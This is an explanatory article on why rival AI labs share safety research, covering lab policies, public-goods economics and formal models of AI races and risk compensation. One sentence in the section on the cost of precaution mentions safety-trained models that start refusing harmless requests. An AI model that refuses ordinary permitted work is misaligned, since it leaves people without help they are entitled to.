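# Open sharing of safety research among competing AI labs

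## What labs share when they share safety research

Companies that compete to build the most capable AI systems also share much of their research on how to keep those systems safe. They publish it, write papers together, release the resulting tools, and occasionally let a competitor test a model. This sharing dates back to at least 2016, when researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of open research questions. The same companies keep plenty of other research in-house, so what they share depends heavily on which work they choose to call safety research.

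### Safety research and capability research

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models of their day. A single general model can write, program and answer questions, whereas an older system might only have played chess.

Safety research aims to make AI systems behave as their makers intend, or to detect when they do not. Capability research aims to enable AI systems to do more, or to do it faster or more cheaply.

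Much safety research happens inside companies that also build frontier models. Anthropic defends this arrangement in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay on its strategy. It argues that some of the worst problems may only appear in systems near human level, and that some safety methods only work on large models. It also argues that interpretability, the study of what a neural network's internal computations represent and do, needs more access than a paying customer gets. If that is right, researchers elsewhere depend heavily on what the labs release. The argument is also convenient for a company that wants to build frontier models. In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the essay, Matuschak complained that it doesn't discuss anyone's incentives, though founders, funders and staff all stand to gain from going faster.

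Both definitions classify research by its purpose, which does not determine its effects. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed together. People compare pairs of a model's outputs, and developers use those comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer. They then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This makes the model behave more as people want, which is a safety gain and also makes it a much better product.

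Anthropic reported in 2023 that people in the field often argued about whether RLHF was "really" safety research. It answered yes, because later safety methods built on RLHF, more honest models can help with safety research, and a safety method that makes money may persuade developers to invest in more of them. The last reason can also count against RLHF, because the money is what makes critics suspicious.

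Shared safety measurements can also reveal something about a model's capabilities. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a starting point for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), one of the proposed measures is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. OpenAI wants common benchmarks like this so that developers can agree on when safeguards have to catch up with the models. But a rival who sees the perplexity of an unreleased model, measured on the same text, also learns something about how far ahead that model is.

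### The cost of precaution

The cost of precaution, which researchers also call the alignment tax, is the time, money and performance a lab gives up to make a system safer. The money might go to people who compare outputs. Performance suffers when a model that refuses dangerous requests starts refusing harmless ones as well. OpenAI gave up time in September 2026, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models to do safety and security work. Anews reported that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be careful without falling behind rivals.

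Shared research can remove only some of this. A lab that reads about a working method avoids the expense of inventing it and of the failed attempts. It still has to run the method on its own models, pay for the computing power, and accept any delay that results. A paper would have saved OpenAI those weeks only if it had made the safety work itself faster.

### Ways of sharing, from least to most exposed

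Publishing a paper is the form of sharing that exposes a lab least, because the lab chooses what to include and when to publish, and can leave out the details that would most help a competitor. Anthropic, for example, has published research on red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output so that its developers can fix the weakness. This category also includes system cards, the reports that labs publish with a new model on its abilities, risks and safety tests.

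Labs can also release code, data or weights (the numbers a network learns in training, which determine how it behaves). A rival can use these straight away instead of rebuilding them from a description, and may find things in them that the original lab missed. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features that are easier to interpret.

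When rival labs co-author a paper, each side sees the other's drafts and dead ends and gets a sense of what the other's researchers think is important. More than 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta co-authored a paper warning that developers may lose the ability to monitor how AI models reason. FoxxeLabs' *Major AI Labs Unite on Safety Warning* called the collaboration unprecedented. It was larger than usual, but the 2016 problem list and the original RLHF paper also had authors from competing labs.

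Confidential disclosure reaches fewer people than a paper does, but it can include far more sensitive information, such as a weakness that nobody has fixed yet or an accident that the public has not heard about. Outsiders also can't check what was shared. In September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) also reported this. Lehane's announcement does not by itself prove that the labs shared confidential information, but they would do so through this kind of contact. The labs also have a standing body for such contact, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded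 in 2023 to work on frontier AI safety.

Finally, a lab can let a rival test its models. The rival chooses the questions and may report faults that the owner would have preferred to find first. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and released the findings in August 2025. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic share findings from joint safety evaluation* (2025) described this as the first public case of two leading labs doing so.

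The order is rough. A paper containing an exact training recipe could easily give away more than an afternoon of supervised testing.

### Open models and slowdowns are separate matters

Sharing safety research is different from releasing a whole model, though people often confuse the two. Releasing an open-weights model, one whose weights anybody can download and run, permanently gives everyone the finished capability. In a July 2026 statement of Anthropic's position, its chief executive Dario Amodei pointed out that a developer can't withdraw weights after release, and can hardly monitor their use or enforce limits on it. He still called open-weights models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

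The companies divide differently over open-weights models than over sharing safety research. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and dozens of others signed a letter that summer urging Washington not to restrict open-weights models, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) named Anthropic as the most prominent holdout. Yet Anthropic has published safety research throughout. The two issues are linked because outside researchers can study the inside of an open model but not of a closed one. The letter's signatories argued that openness makes safeguards easier to develop, while Amodei thought the opposite was at least as likely.

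Agreeing to slow down is also different from sharing safety research. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) made this distinction early, describing cooperation as taking proper precautions, which developers can do while still competing. By September 2026, the company was asking for more. Fortune (2026) reported that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and mandatory safety rules, and OpenAI itself asked for shared standards on "when development should slow or stop".

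When a lab publishes a safety method, anyone can use it, even rivals that share nothing in return, whereas a lab that slows down alone falls behind. Slowing down together also carries a legal risk. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, an October 2026 newsletter issue from the Center for AI Safety, mentions a lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to hold back their products.

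### The stated policies of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's Charter sets out the company's principles for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who has tracked the company's changing language, dates the Charter to April 2018. In it, OpenAI committed to providing "public goods", which it said meant publishing most of its AI research for the time being. The company expected that growing concerns about safety and security would lead it to publish less of its work in the usual way, but would also make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards.

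The clause forecasts ("we expect") that OpenAI will publish less overall but put more weight on sharing safety work, and it gives no number of papers to which anyone could hold the company. Earlier in the Charter, OpenAI commits more firmly to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to driving broad adoption of that research across the AI community. That same year, OpenAI retreated from openness elsewhere. Willison compared successive versions of its filed mission statement and found that it had deleted a sentence about wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way".

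OpenAI still had the Charter, including its publication clause, on its website in June 2026, but the company now has a second set of principles, and it is unclear how the two fit together. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) listed five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He promised to work with other companies on new risks but did not mention publishing research or the Charter. Euronews (2026) noted that the new text also omits the Charter's pledge to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. Altman's silence on the Charter is somewhat at odds with his promise to be open about when, how and why the company's operating principles change. In June 2026 OpenAI described its public policy agenda as a translation of "our mission and our principles".

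OpenAI has probably neither repealed the publication clause nor renewed it, though the company still recommends the second half of it. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that frontier labs should share safety research and what they learn about new risks. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) adds a call for common measurements and incident reporting. These are proposals for the whole industry, however, which are weaker than a commitment by OpenAI to share its own work.

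Anthropic drew its line by type of research. In the 2023 essay Anthropic sorted its projects into three groups:

- Capabilities: work that makes models better at tasks in general, such as more efficient language models or better reinforcement learning algorithms.
- Alignment capabilities: new training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless. RLHF is in this group.
- Alignment science: work to find out whether models are really aligned (whether they do what people intend) and whether the training methods will hold up in stronger models. Interpretability is in this group.

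Anthropic said that it generally does not publish capabilities work because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It was similarly cautious about releasing its model Claude. It trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, and began to deploy it only once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

In the essay, Anthropic makes no matching promise to publish everything in the other two groups. It wrote that it had focused on releasing a steady stream of safety research, which describes a practice and leaves the company free to withhold any particular result. The word "generally" also allows exceptions for capabilities research. Anthropic decides which group a project belongs to, too. This matters most for the middle group, where the company admits that the methods are often economically valuable.

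The essay was still on Anthropic's website in July 2026 and still included the sentence about capabilities research. That is weak evidence about how the company now decides what to publish, since companies leave old pages up for many reasons.

OpenAI cites safety and security as its reasons for publishing less, and Anthropic cites the pace of progress. Both reasons justify keeping commercially valuable research from competitors, which an ordinary company would do anyway, so withholding research reveals little about a lab's motives. It is more informative when a lab gives away safety work that its rivals could make money from.

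### Three claims about sharing

The usual argument for sharing safety research is that it makes precautions cheaper for rivals. OpenAI argued in 2019 that lowering the cost and difficulty of safety measures would reduce the temptation to skip them. This works only if another lab adopts the published method, and does so sooner or at less expense than it would have managed alone. Matuschak doubted that this follows automatically, and asked whether other labs would take any notice of the safety work that Anthropic publishes. Even if they do, total risk might not fall by much, because a lab may respond to a gain in safety by moving faster or being more ambitious, which economists call risk compensation. Free riding, the use of research that others paid for without contributing any, doesn't weaken the borrower's precautions, but it may leave too few labs willing to pay for the next method.

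A second claim is that sharing increases trust between labs. Labs are more likely to take precautions if they believe their competitors will too, and OpenAI suggested that joint work on safety benchmarks and openness about safety spending could build that belief. It also warned that one lab's loss of trust can cause others to stop cooperating. Joint papers are weak evidence of trust, because labs risk little by writing them. Stronger evidence would be labs moving on to forms of sharing that leave them more exposed, or keeping a promise to one another when breaking it would have benefited them.

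The third claim, that safety publications have leaked capability advances, counts against sharing. A capability leak happens when a paper or tool that a lab released for safety reasons gives its rivals a capability advance. RLHF is the obvious candidate. Showing that a leak mattered requires evidence that a competitor used the published method and would otherwise have developed it later or not at all.

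## The case for giving safety research to rivals

Companies don't normally spend money to make a competitor's work easier. The argument that AI labs should do so rests on the claims that many people can use the same knowledge at once and that an accident at one lab could hurt all the others.

### Why a lab might want safer rivals

A public good is non-rival, meaning one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can stop others from using it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) gives a stable climate as an example. Ocean fish stocks don't qualify, because each catch leaves fewer fish, and neither do satellite networks, because their owners can cut people off.

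Knowledge is non-rival. If Anthropic finds a way to tell when a model is lying, Google DeepMind can use it too without depriving Anthropic of it. The chips and researchers behind the discovery are rival, since they can only do one job at a time. Knowledge is excludable when a lab keeps it secret, and publishing turns it into a public good. Blomquist and colleagues expect such secrecy to be temporary, because safety findings tend to influence the whole field eventually.

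An accident at one company can also hurt its competitors. OpenAI gives the example of the nuclear industry. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the industry created and funded a private body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, to evaluate plants and share the results. An operator with a perfect record still had reason to pay, because another company's accident could turn the public against nuclear power as a whole.

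Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the extreme case, in which a catastrophe at any lab wipes out what every lab stood to gain. With three labs racing at full speed, his illustrative figures put the probability of catastrophe at 75%. Gan doesn't model the publication of safety research, but his equations give a rough idea of its value. Suppose one lab finds a method that halves the hazard from any lab using it, and no lab changes speed. The probability of catastrophe falls to 68.5% if the lab keeps the method to itself, and to 50% if all three labs use it. A lab that made its own work perfectly safe would still face a 60% chance of catastrophe because of the other two.

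The 75% is an assumption made for this scenario, not an estimate, and labs might well speed up once they felt safer. But sharing is better than secrecy here whatever the starting figure, as long as rivals use the method and don't respond by taking more risk.

A lab can benefit from a rival's smaller accidents. If a rival's chatbot gives someone terrible medical advice, that person may switch to a different chatbot. The case for helping rivals is therefore strongest for preventing disasters that would destroy lives or public trust on a large scale, and weakest for preventing ordinary product faults.

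### Why labs would still do too little

Suppose a research project costs $10 million and would be worth $4 million to each of four labs. Together they would gain $16 million, so the project is worth doing. But no lab will pay $10 million to gain $4 million, and each would rather wait for another lab to fund it. Blomquist and colleagues describe AI safety as this kind of problem, in which the company that takes the measures bears the costs while many others can free ride on the benefits.

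The economist Mancur Olson identified an exception, which he called a privileged group, where at least one member gains enough to pay for the good alone. If one of the four labs stood to gain $12 million, it would fund the project even if the others contributed nothing. Blomquist and colleagues apply Olson's idea to powerful states, but it could also fit a leading lab with a great deal to lose.

Even four labs that pooled their money would probably spend too little on safety research, because some of the benefit goes to people outside the industry. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that when AI systems produce non-consensual intimate images, the victims bear much of the harm. Exploratory research has a further problem, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), because the spending comes up front and the findings spill over to others.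 One remedy it suggests is for governments to require AI firms to buy insurance from a mutual, an insurer the firms own together. This would in effect force the firms into a joint venture on safety research.

Competition doesn't always make firms invest too little in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing firms, which build products on it. The competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, while the supplier may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full value of its investment. Frontier labs look more like the supplier, but the model has only one supplier, so it can't show how rival labs would treat one another.

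Once a lab has paid for research, publishing the results adds little expense, and the main drawback is the advantage it gives competitors. But a lab that expects to give its results away has less reason to fund the research. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2016) discusses this problem for AI research in general, drawing on the economists Joseph Schumpeter and Kenneth Arrow. He was unsure whether a rule pushing every developer towards openness would speed up progress or slow it down. He was more confident that a single lab choosing to be more open would speed it up, since its choice would leave other labs' incentives mostly unchanged.

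### Competition as a collective action problem

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition could push AI companies into taking less care than they would like. All three worked at OpenAI, which summarised the paper in a post on cooperation that year.

Suppose coming first is worth more than coming second. One company cuts its spending on safety to go faster, which improves its chances and worsens everyone else's, so the others cut their spending too. They end up in roughly the same order as before, but with riskier systems. This is a collective action problem, because the companies would be better off if they all kept up their safety spending, but each expects to do better by cutting its own.

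Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues think they mostly avoid racing in the same way because regulation, lawsuits and customers penalize them for their failures. Those pressures are weaker in AI because customers and regulators can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and the harm may fall on third parties.

To find out what would help, they used a simple game between two companies, each of which can be careful or careless. For either company, there are four possible outcomes:

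- *a* is the value to it of both companies being careful.
- *b* is the value of being careful while its rival is careless.
- *c* is the value of being careless while its rival is careful.
- *d* is the value of both being careless.

If the company thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, it should be careful when:

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

Each of their five factors changes one of these quantities.

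| Factor | What makes cooperation more likely | Change |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The company is more confident that its rival will be careful | *p* rises |
| Shared upside | Both gain more when both are careful | *a* rises |
| Low exposure | A company loses less by being careful alone | *b* rises |
| Low advantage | A company gains less by being careless alone | *c* falls |
| Shared downside | Both lose more when both are careless | *d* falls |

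In an invented example where *a* is 6, *b* is 0, *c* is 5 and *d* is 2, the company should be careful only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful. Raising *b* to 1, so that being careful alone hurts less, lowers that threshold to a half, and also reducing *c* to 4 lowers it to a third. But if being careless is better for the company whatever the rival does, trusting the rival more gives it no reason to be careful.

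The game is crude, as Askell and colleagues acknowledged. Real companies can be more or less careful, and may neglect safety without meaning to. The analysis also assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, which may not exist, because latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Real companies also deal with each other repeatedly, which generally makes cooperation easier than in a single game.

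### What joint research is supposed to change

Askell and colleagues proposed four strategies. Companies and others could correct false beliefs about the risks of AI and how much the companies' interests conflict. They could collaborate on research and engineering. They could open more of their work to outside oversight, preferably in small steps, so that nobody has much to gain by backing out at any stage. And they could reward high safety standards, for example with early access to new computing hardware, or penalise low ones.

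Their case for joint research is brief. They list several benefits and name the factors that each should affect, mostly without explaining the connection.

Sharing technical insights, such as solutions to safety problems, should reduce both a careful lab's exposure and a careless rival's advantage. The careful lab falls less far behind because it no longer has to invent the safety method itself, and the rival gains less of a lead by skipping it.

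Joint work should also show companies who is working on what, through public information about joint investments and through conversations between researchers. Askell and colleagues connect this with high trust and shared downside. The connection with trust makes sense, since a lab can see that its rival's staff really are spending time on safety. The connection with shared downside is less clear, but perhaps researchers who talk to each other get a better idea of how badly things could go if everyone cut corners.

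Two kinds of joint work are supposed to benefit all the companies involved. Projects for the public good make the benefits of AI more concrete, and analysis of a particular system's risks could help companies make better decisions about what to publish and release.

Joint research is supposed to help with all five factors, but Askell and colleagues mean "active and explicit research collaboration". A lab that posts a paper and never talks to its competitors gives them little beyond the technical insights. Its rivals learn what it has studied, which might build a little trust, but they don't learn whether it uses the method on its own models. The case for one-way publishing therefore depends mainly on exposure and advantage, and on whether the method makes precautions substantially cheaper.

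There was little active collaboration between AI companies in 2019. Askell and colleagues gave several reasons, including that companies were reluctant to publish some results early or at all, and that research was hard to separate from product plans and private infrastructure. They suggested starting with problems whose solutions many companies could use, such as formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a specification), common benchmarks, and datasets for safety research. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) also recommended joint safety research, as a way to avoid a race to the bottom.

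### Which kinds of openness help

Bostrom's paper is mostly about whether AI developers should release their source code and publish their algorithms and scientific ideas. He worried about the effect of such openness near the end of a race to build superintelligent AI. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can stay close to the front.

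An AI developer with close competitors can't easily pause. Bostrom imagined a system that needs another six months of work on its controls after everything else is finished. A developer who did that work might lose the lead to someone less careful. The leader also couldn't easily accept a safety method that made its system perform worse. A developer would need a very large lead to use a safe version that ran a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

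Gan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for an ideal case in which every lab publishes every capability finding immediately, because no lab could then get ahead by rushing. He accepts that real releases are late and incomplete, which restores part of the incentive to race.

Bostrom made an exception for safety, calling openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good" as long as it doesn't spill over too much into other kinds of openness. He kept that judgement in the journal version published in 2017. The passage is only three sentences long, so most of the reasoning has to come from elsewhere in the paper.

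One reason to share safety research is that outsiders may be especially useful for it. Developers get plenty of feedback about whether their system is capable but much less about whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. Bostrom also thought that outsiders might be more willing than insiders to work on a public good. Sharing a control technique also doesn't help a rival catch up, provided the technique does nothing for performance, while releasing all research would help rivals more. Bostrom expected safety work to be fairly open anyway, so he thought general openness would mostly speed up other research and leave less time to prepare.

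The condition about spillover is serious. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety measures may advance capabilities, and others may require advanced capabilities to work. RLHF, for instance, would be hard to publish without some spillover.

In *Clopen AI* (2016), a reply to Bostrom, the AI safety researcher Krakovna suggested sharing technical information selectively. She considered papers and data less dangerous to share than code, because a neural network's results are difficult to reproduce from a paper alone. A developer could also publish the code that defines a system's objective and withhold the code that optimises it. People could then check what the system was supposed to pursue without being able to build it. Krakovna wanted the leading companies to agree on guidelines for this, though she admitted that it would be hard to verify how much a company was sharing.

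### Selfish reasons to publish

A lab may publish to attract researchers, even if it doesn't care whether its rivals are safe. Bostrom thought this was an important reason to publish. Researchers like to publish because it builds their reputation with colleagues and future employers, and he suspected that this matters most to talented people early in their careers. A lab that bans publication may have to pay these researchers more or do without them.

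Managers also benefit, because outside reactions give them a standard for judging their own researchers and good papers bring the company prestige. Krakovna mentioned recognition too, along with replicability, which lets other people find mistakes in an experiment by rerunning it. A company could then learn about a weakness in a safety method before relying on the method in a product.

Doing original research also helps a company understand other people's research, an ability economists call absorptive capacity. This makes free riding harder. A lab with no interpretability researchers may struggle to use a rival's interpretability paper. However, absorptive capacity is a reason to do research rather than to share it, since a lab could build it without publishing anything.

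Publishing an idea does not immediately destroy the originator's advantage. Copying takes time and effort, and the originator may own something else that the idea makes more valuable. Bostrom gives the example of a mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore. Other companies can copy the technique, but the inventor still profits from its own deposits. Similarly, a lab might publish a safety method and still profit from its own model that uses it.

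Most of these reasons apply equally to capability research, so they help explain why AI labs publish at all, but not why they would publish safety research in particular. They may also lead labs to favour work that impresses other researchers over the tedious engineering details a rival would need to use a method.

### Rivals may not adopt it, and the giver may lose by it

Bostrom and Askell et al. argue from theory, and neither paper tests whether labs adopt safety methods that their competitors publish. Bostrom's analysis gives a reason to doubt that they do, because a lab in a close race may refuse even a free method if it makes a model slower or less capable. Some controls may also need to fit a particular system, in which case a rival would have to redo much of the work.

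A lab that publishes its safety research may also lose a product advantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that firms investing heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that prioritize speed. Giving away the results could make this worse, because a rival gets the method free and can spend what it saved on faster development.

A lab worth $100 billion gains $100 million in expected value if sharing a safety method lowers the chance of an industry-wide disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. A lab that cared only about profit would still keep the method to itself if it could earn more that way. Askell and colleagues treated this pure profit motive as a worst case. They didn't believe that companies care only about profit, and they warned that the assumption could become self-fulfilling.

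The seriousness of each objection depends on whether customers can recognise a safer model. If they can, and will pay more for it, rivals have a good reason to adopt the method, but the lab that shares it loses a selling point. If they can't, that lab loses less, but rivals have less reason to adopt the method. Rivals should be easy to persuade to use a method like RLHF, which visibly improves the product, but this is also the kind of method a lab has most reason to keep to itself.

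## When cheaper safety lowers risk: the formal models

A lab that reads about a cheaper safety method can use it to make the same system safer, or to build a more powerful system at the same risk. Economists and AI researchers have modelled this choice as a race in which each competitor decides how much safety to give up for a better chance of winning. Few of them set out to study research sharing, but their models help identify when a cheaper precaution would reduce the risk of disaster.

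### A race between two labs

Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth 100. If both take a precaution, or both skip it, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one lab takes the precaution, it falls behind and its chance of winning drops by *d*. The winner's system may then cause a disaster that leaves both labs with nothing. The probability is 5% if the winner took the precaution and 20% if it didn't.

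If *d* is 0.20, a lab that skips the precaution while its rival takes it wins 70% of the time, and its expected payoff is 0.70 × 0.80 × 100 = 56. The other payoffs are calculated the same way.

| Cost of precaution | The lab's choice | Rival takes the precaution | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0.20 | Take it | 47.5 | 28.5 |
| *d* = 0.20 | Skip it | 56 | 40 |
| *d* = 0.05 | Take it | 47.5 | 42.75 |
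| *d* = 0.05 | Skip it | 44 | 40 |

At *d* = 0.20, each lab does better by skipping, whatever its rival does. Both labs therefore skip and get 40 each, although they would get 47.5 each if both were careful.

Now suppose one lab finds and publishes a much quicker way to take the precaution, so that *d* falls to 0.05. Each lab then does better by taking the precaution, whatever its rival does. The probability of disaster falls from 20% to 5%, and each lab gains 7.5, including the one that published the method.

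A smaller improvement might not have changed either lab's choice. A lab gains from taking the precaution only when *d* is below about 0.094 if its rival is careful, or below about 0.079 if its rival is careless. If a new method cut *d* from 0.20 to 0.10, both labs would still skip the precaution. Between 0.079 and 0.094, each lab does best by copying its rival, and this is the only range in the example where trust matters.

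The good result also depends on the labs continuing to build the same systems. Suppose they adopt the method but spend the saving on more powerful and riskier systems, until the probability of disaster is 20% even with the precaution. Each lab still wins half the time, so each gets 40, as before, which is complete risk compensation. A lab whose rival stayed at a 5% risk of disaster would have reason to build the riskier system if doing so raised its own chance of winning above about 59%.

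### Racing to the Precipice

Several later models build on one by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. They imagine *n* teams racing to build the first true AI, and use four other quantities:

- *c* is a team's capability, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ.
- *s* is the level of safety the team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
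- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.
- μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is small, a team can gain a lot of ground by skimping on safety.

The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

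The solution is easiest to follow when all the teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it, while losing is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. It stops trying to overtake when these are equal, which gives:

*s* = Δ / *e*

If the lead is at least *e*, the leader can maintain complete safety. With maximum enmity and a lead of 0.4, the AI has only a 40% chance of being safe.

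Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which each team knows only its own capability, and in which nobody knows anything. For two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| μ | *e* | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
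| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The absolute numbers mean little because nobody knows μ for real labs, but the comparisons are more useful. Risk falls as capability matters more, because cutting corners then gives a team less of an advantage. It also falls as enmity falls. Adding teams usually raises the risk. With μ at 2, maximum enmity and full information, the risk is 42% with two teams and 67% with five.

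Teams that know nothing about their own or their rivals' capability are always the safest, and Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard. A leader who can see a rival close behind takes more risk, and so does a team that knows its own capability is low. Which kind of knowledge increases risk more depends on the other quantities, as the table's third row shows.

### What sharing does to the leader's margin

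Armstrong and colleagues' model has no variable for shared safety research. They mention sharing technologies or discoveries only as a way to reduce enmity, along with building trust and merging projects. If sharing safety research halved enmity (*e*) from 1 to 0.5, with μ at 2 and full information, the risk would fall from 42% to 23%.

Adding a price for safety is straightforward, though. Suppose complete safety costs a team *k* points of its score instead of 1. The leader's safety level is then:

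*s* = Δ / (*k* × *e*)

Halving *k* has the same effect as doubling μ. This fits *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, where Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) interpret μ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

A published method that makes safety cheaper lowers *k*, but it may also help the runner-up catch up, which shrinks the lead, Δ. With a lead of 0.4 and both *k* and *e* at 1, the probability of disaster is 60%. If the method halves *k*, the risk falls to 40% when the lead shrinks to 0.3 but rises to 80% when it shrinks to 0.1. With enmity unchanged, sharing lowers the risk only if it cuts *k* by a larger proportion than it cuts the lead.

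This is the strongest formal argument for worrying about capability leaks, but it assumes the most capable team always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager considered this unrealistic in *Information in risky technology races*, because luck plays a part in developing any new technology. They added a measure of decisiveness, or how reliably the more capable team wins. When decisiveness is low, teams gain too little from cutting corners to justify the risk, and the race is perfectly safe whatever they know. As decisiveness rises, private information is at first the most dangerous case, and public information becomes the most dangerous only in highly decisive races.

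Emery-Xu and colleagues pointed out that leading AI labs regularly published their capability results and still invested significantly in safety, which the 2013 model wouldn't predict. This is fairly weak evidence, because the observation is several years old and publishing results isn't the same as revealing the capability of an unreleased model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the losing team contribute to the overall level of safety. They call this "safety-sharing", meaning shared responsibility for an accident, not shared research. The leader takes less care because it no longer bears the full effect of its own choices. Weaker teams take more care, but the leader's shirking is the stronger effect. For cases where losers can cause a disaster, they suggested giving the leader more reason to be careful, for example by sharing safety knowledge with it. Most discussion of sharing is instead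 about knowledge passing from the leader to everyone else.

Narrowing the gap between competitors can make a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states whose technical knowledge grows over time. In each period, a state can deploy a more powerful or a safer version of the technology, or wait until it understands the technology better. When enmity is moderate, or the laggard is hopelessly far behind, the laggard doesn't gamble on safety, and catching up raises the shared risk. When enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it is already cutting corners to have any chance of winning, and catching up lowers the risk. So a leak to a desperate competitor in second place might reduce the risk somewhat, but a leader could hardly rely on that when deciding what to publish.

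### When labs spend the safety gain

In the 2013 model, a cheaper precaution always makes the leader safer if its lead stays the same. Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe allowed for risk compensation in a 2022 working paper on the trade-off between safety and performance. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* introduces their model with a puzzle in which researchers discover a fairly cheap way to align many AI systems and explain it to every relevant company and government, yet several years later the systems companies deploy are just as risky as before.

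Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the web app with Trager, explains how this could happen. A curve shows the greatest safety each company can achieve at each level of performance. The breakthrough raises the curve, so a company that kept its performance the same would be safer. But the company can also use the breakthrough to build something more powerful, and competition pushes it to do so.

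A simpler contest shows how much of the gain can disappear. Two labs competing for a fixed prize each choose a level of performance *p*, up to a technical limit of 100 units. Each unit adds *h* to the probability that the lab's system causes a disaster if it wins, and the losing lab gets nothing. Suppose first that a lab's chance of winning is its share of the two labs' total performance. Each lab raises its performance until the proportional gain in its chance of winning, 1/(2*p*), equals the proportional loss of safety, *h*/(1 − *hp*). This gives *hp* = 1/3, so the risk of disaster stays at one third as *h* falls, until the labs reach the performance limit.

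Suppose instead that the size of the lead matters, and each extra unit of lead raises a lab's odds of winning by about 3%. The proportional gain from another unit is then about 0.015 no matter how powerful the systems already are, so *hp* = 1 − *h*/0.015 below the limit.

| Risk per unit (*h*) | Winning depends on share: performance | Risk | Winning depends on lead: performance | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
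| 1% | 33 | 33% | 33 | 33% |
| 0.5% | 67 | 33% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.2% | 100 | 20% | 100 | 20% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 10% | 100 | 10% |

When winning depends on share, a method that halves the danger leaves the risk unchanged, because both labs double their performance. When winning depends on the lead, the same method raises the risk from 33% to 50%. Under either rule, better methods reduce the risk once the labs have hit the limit.

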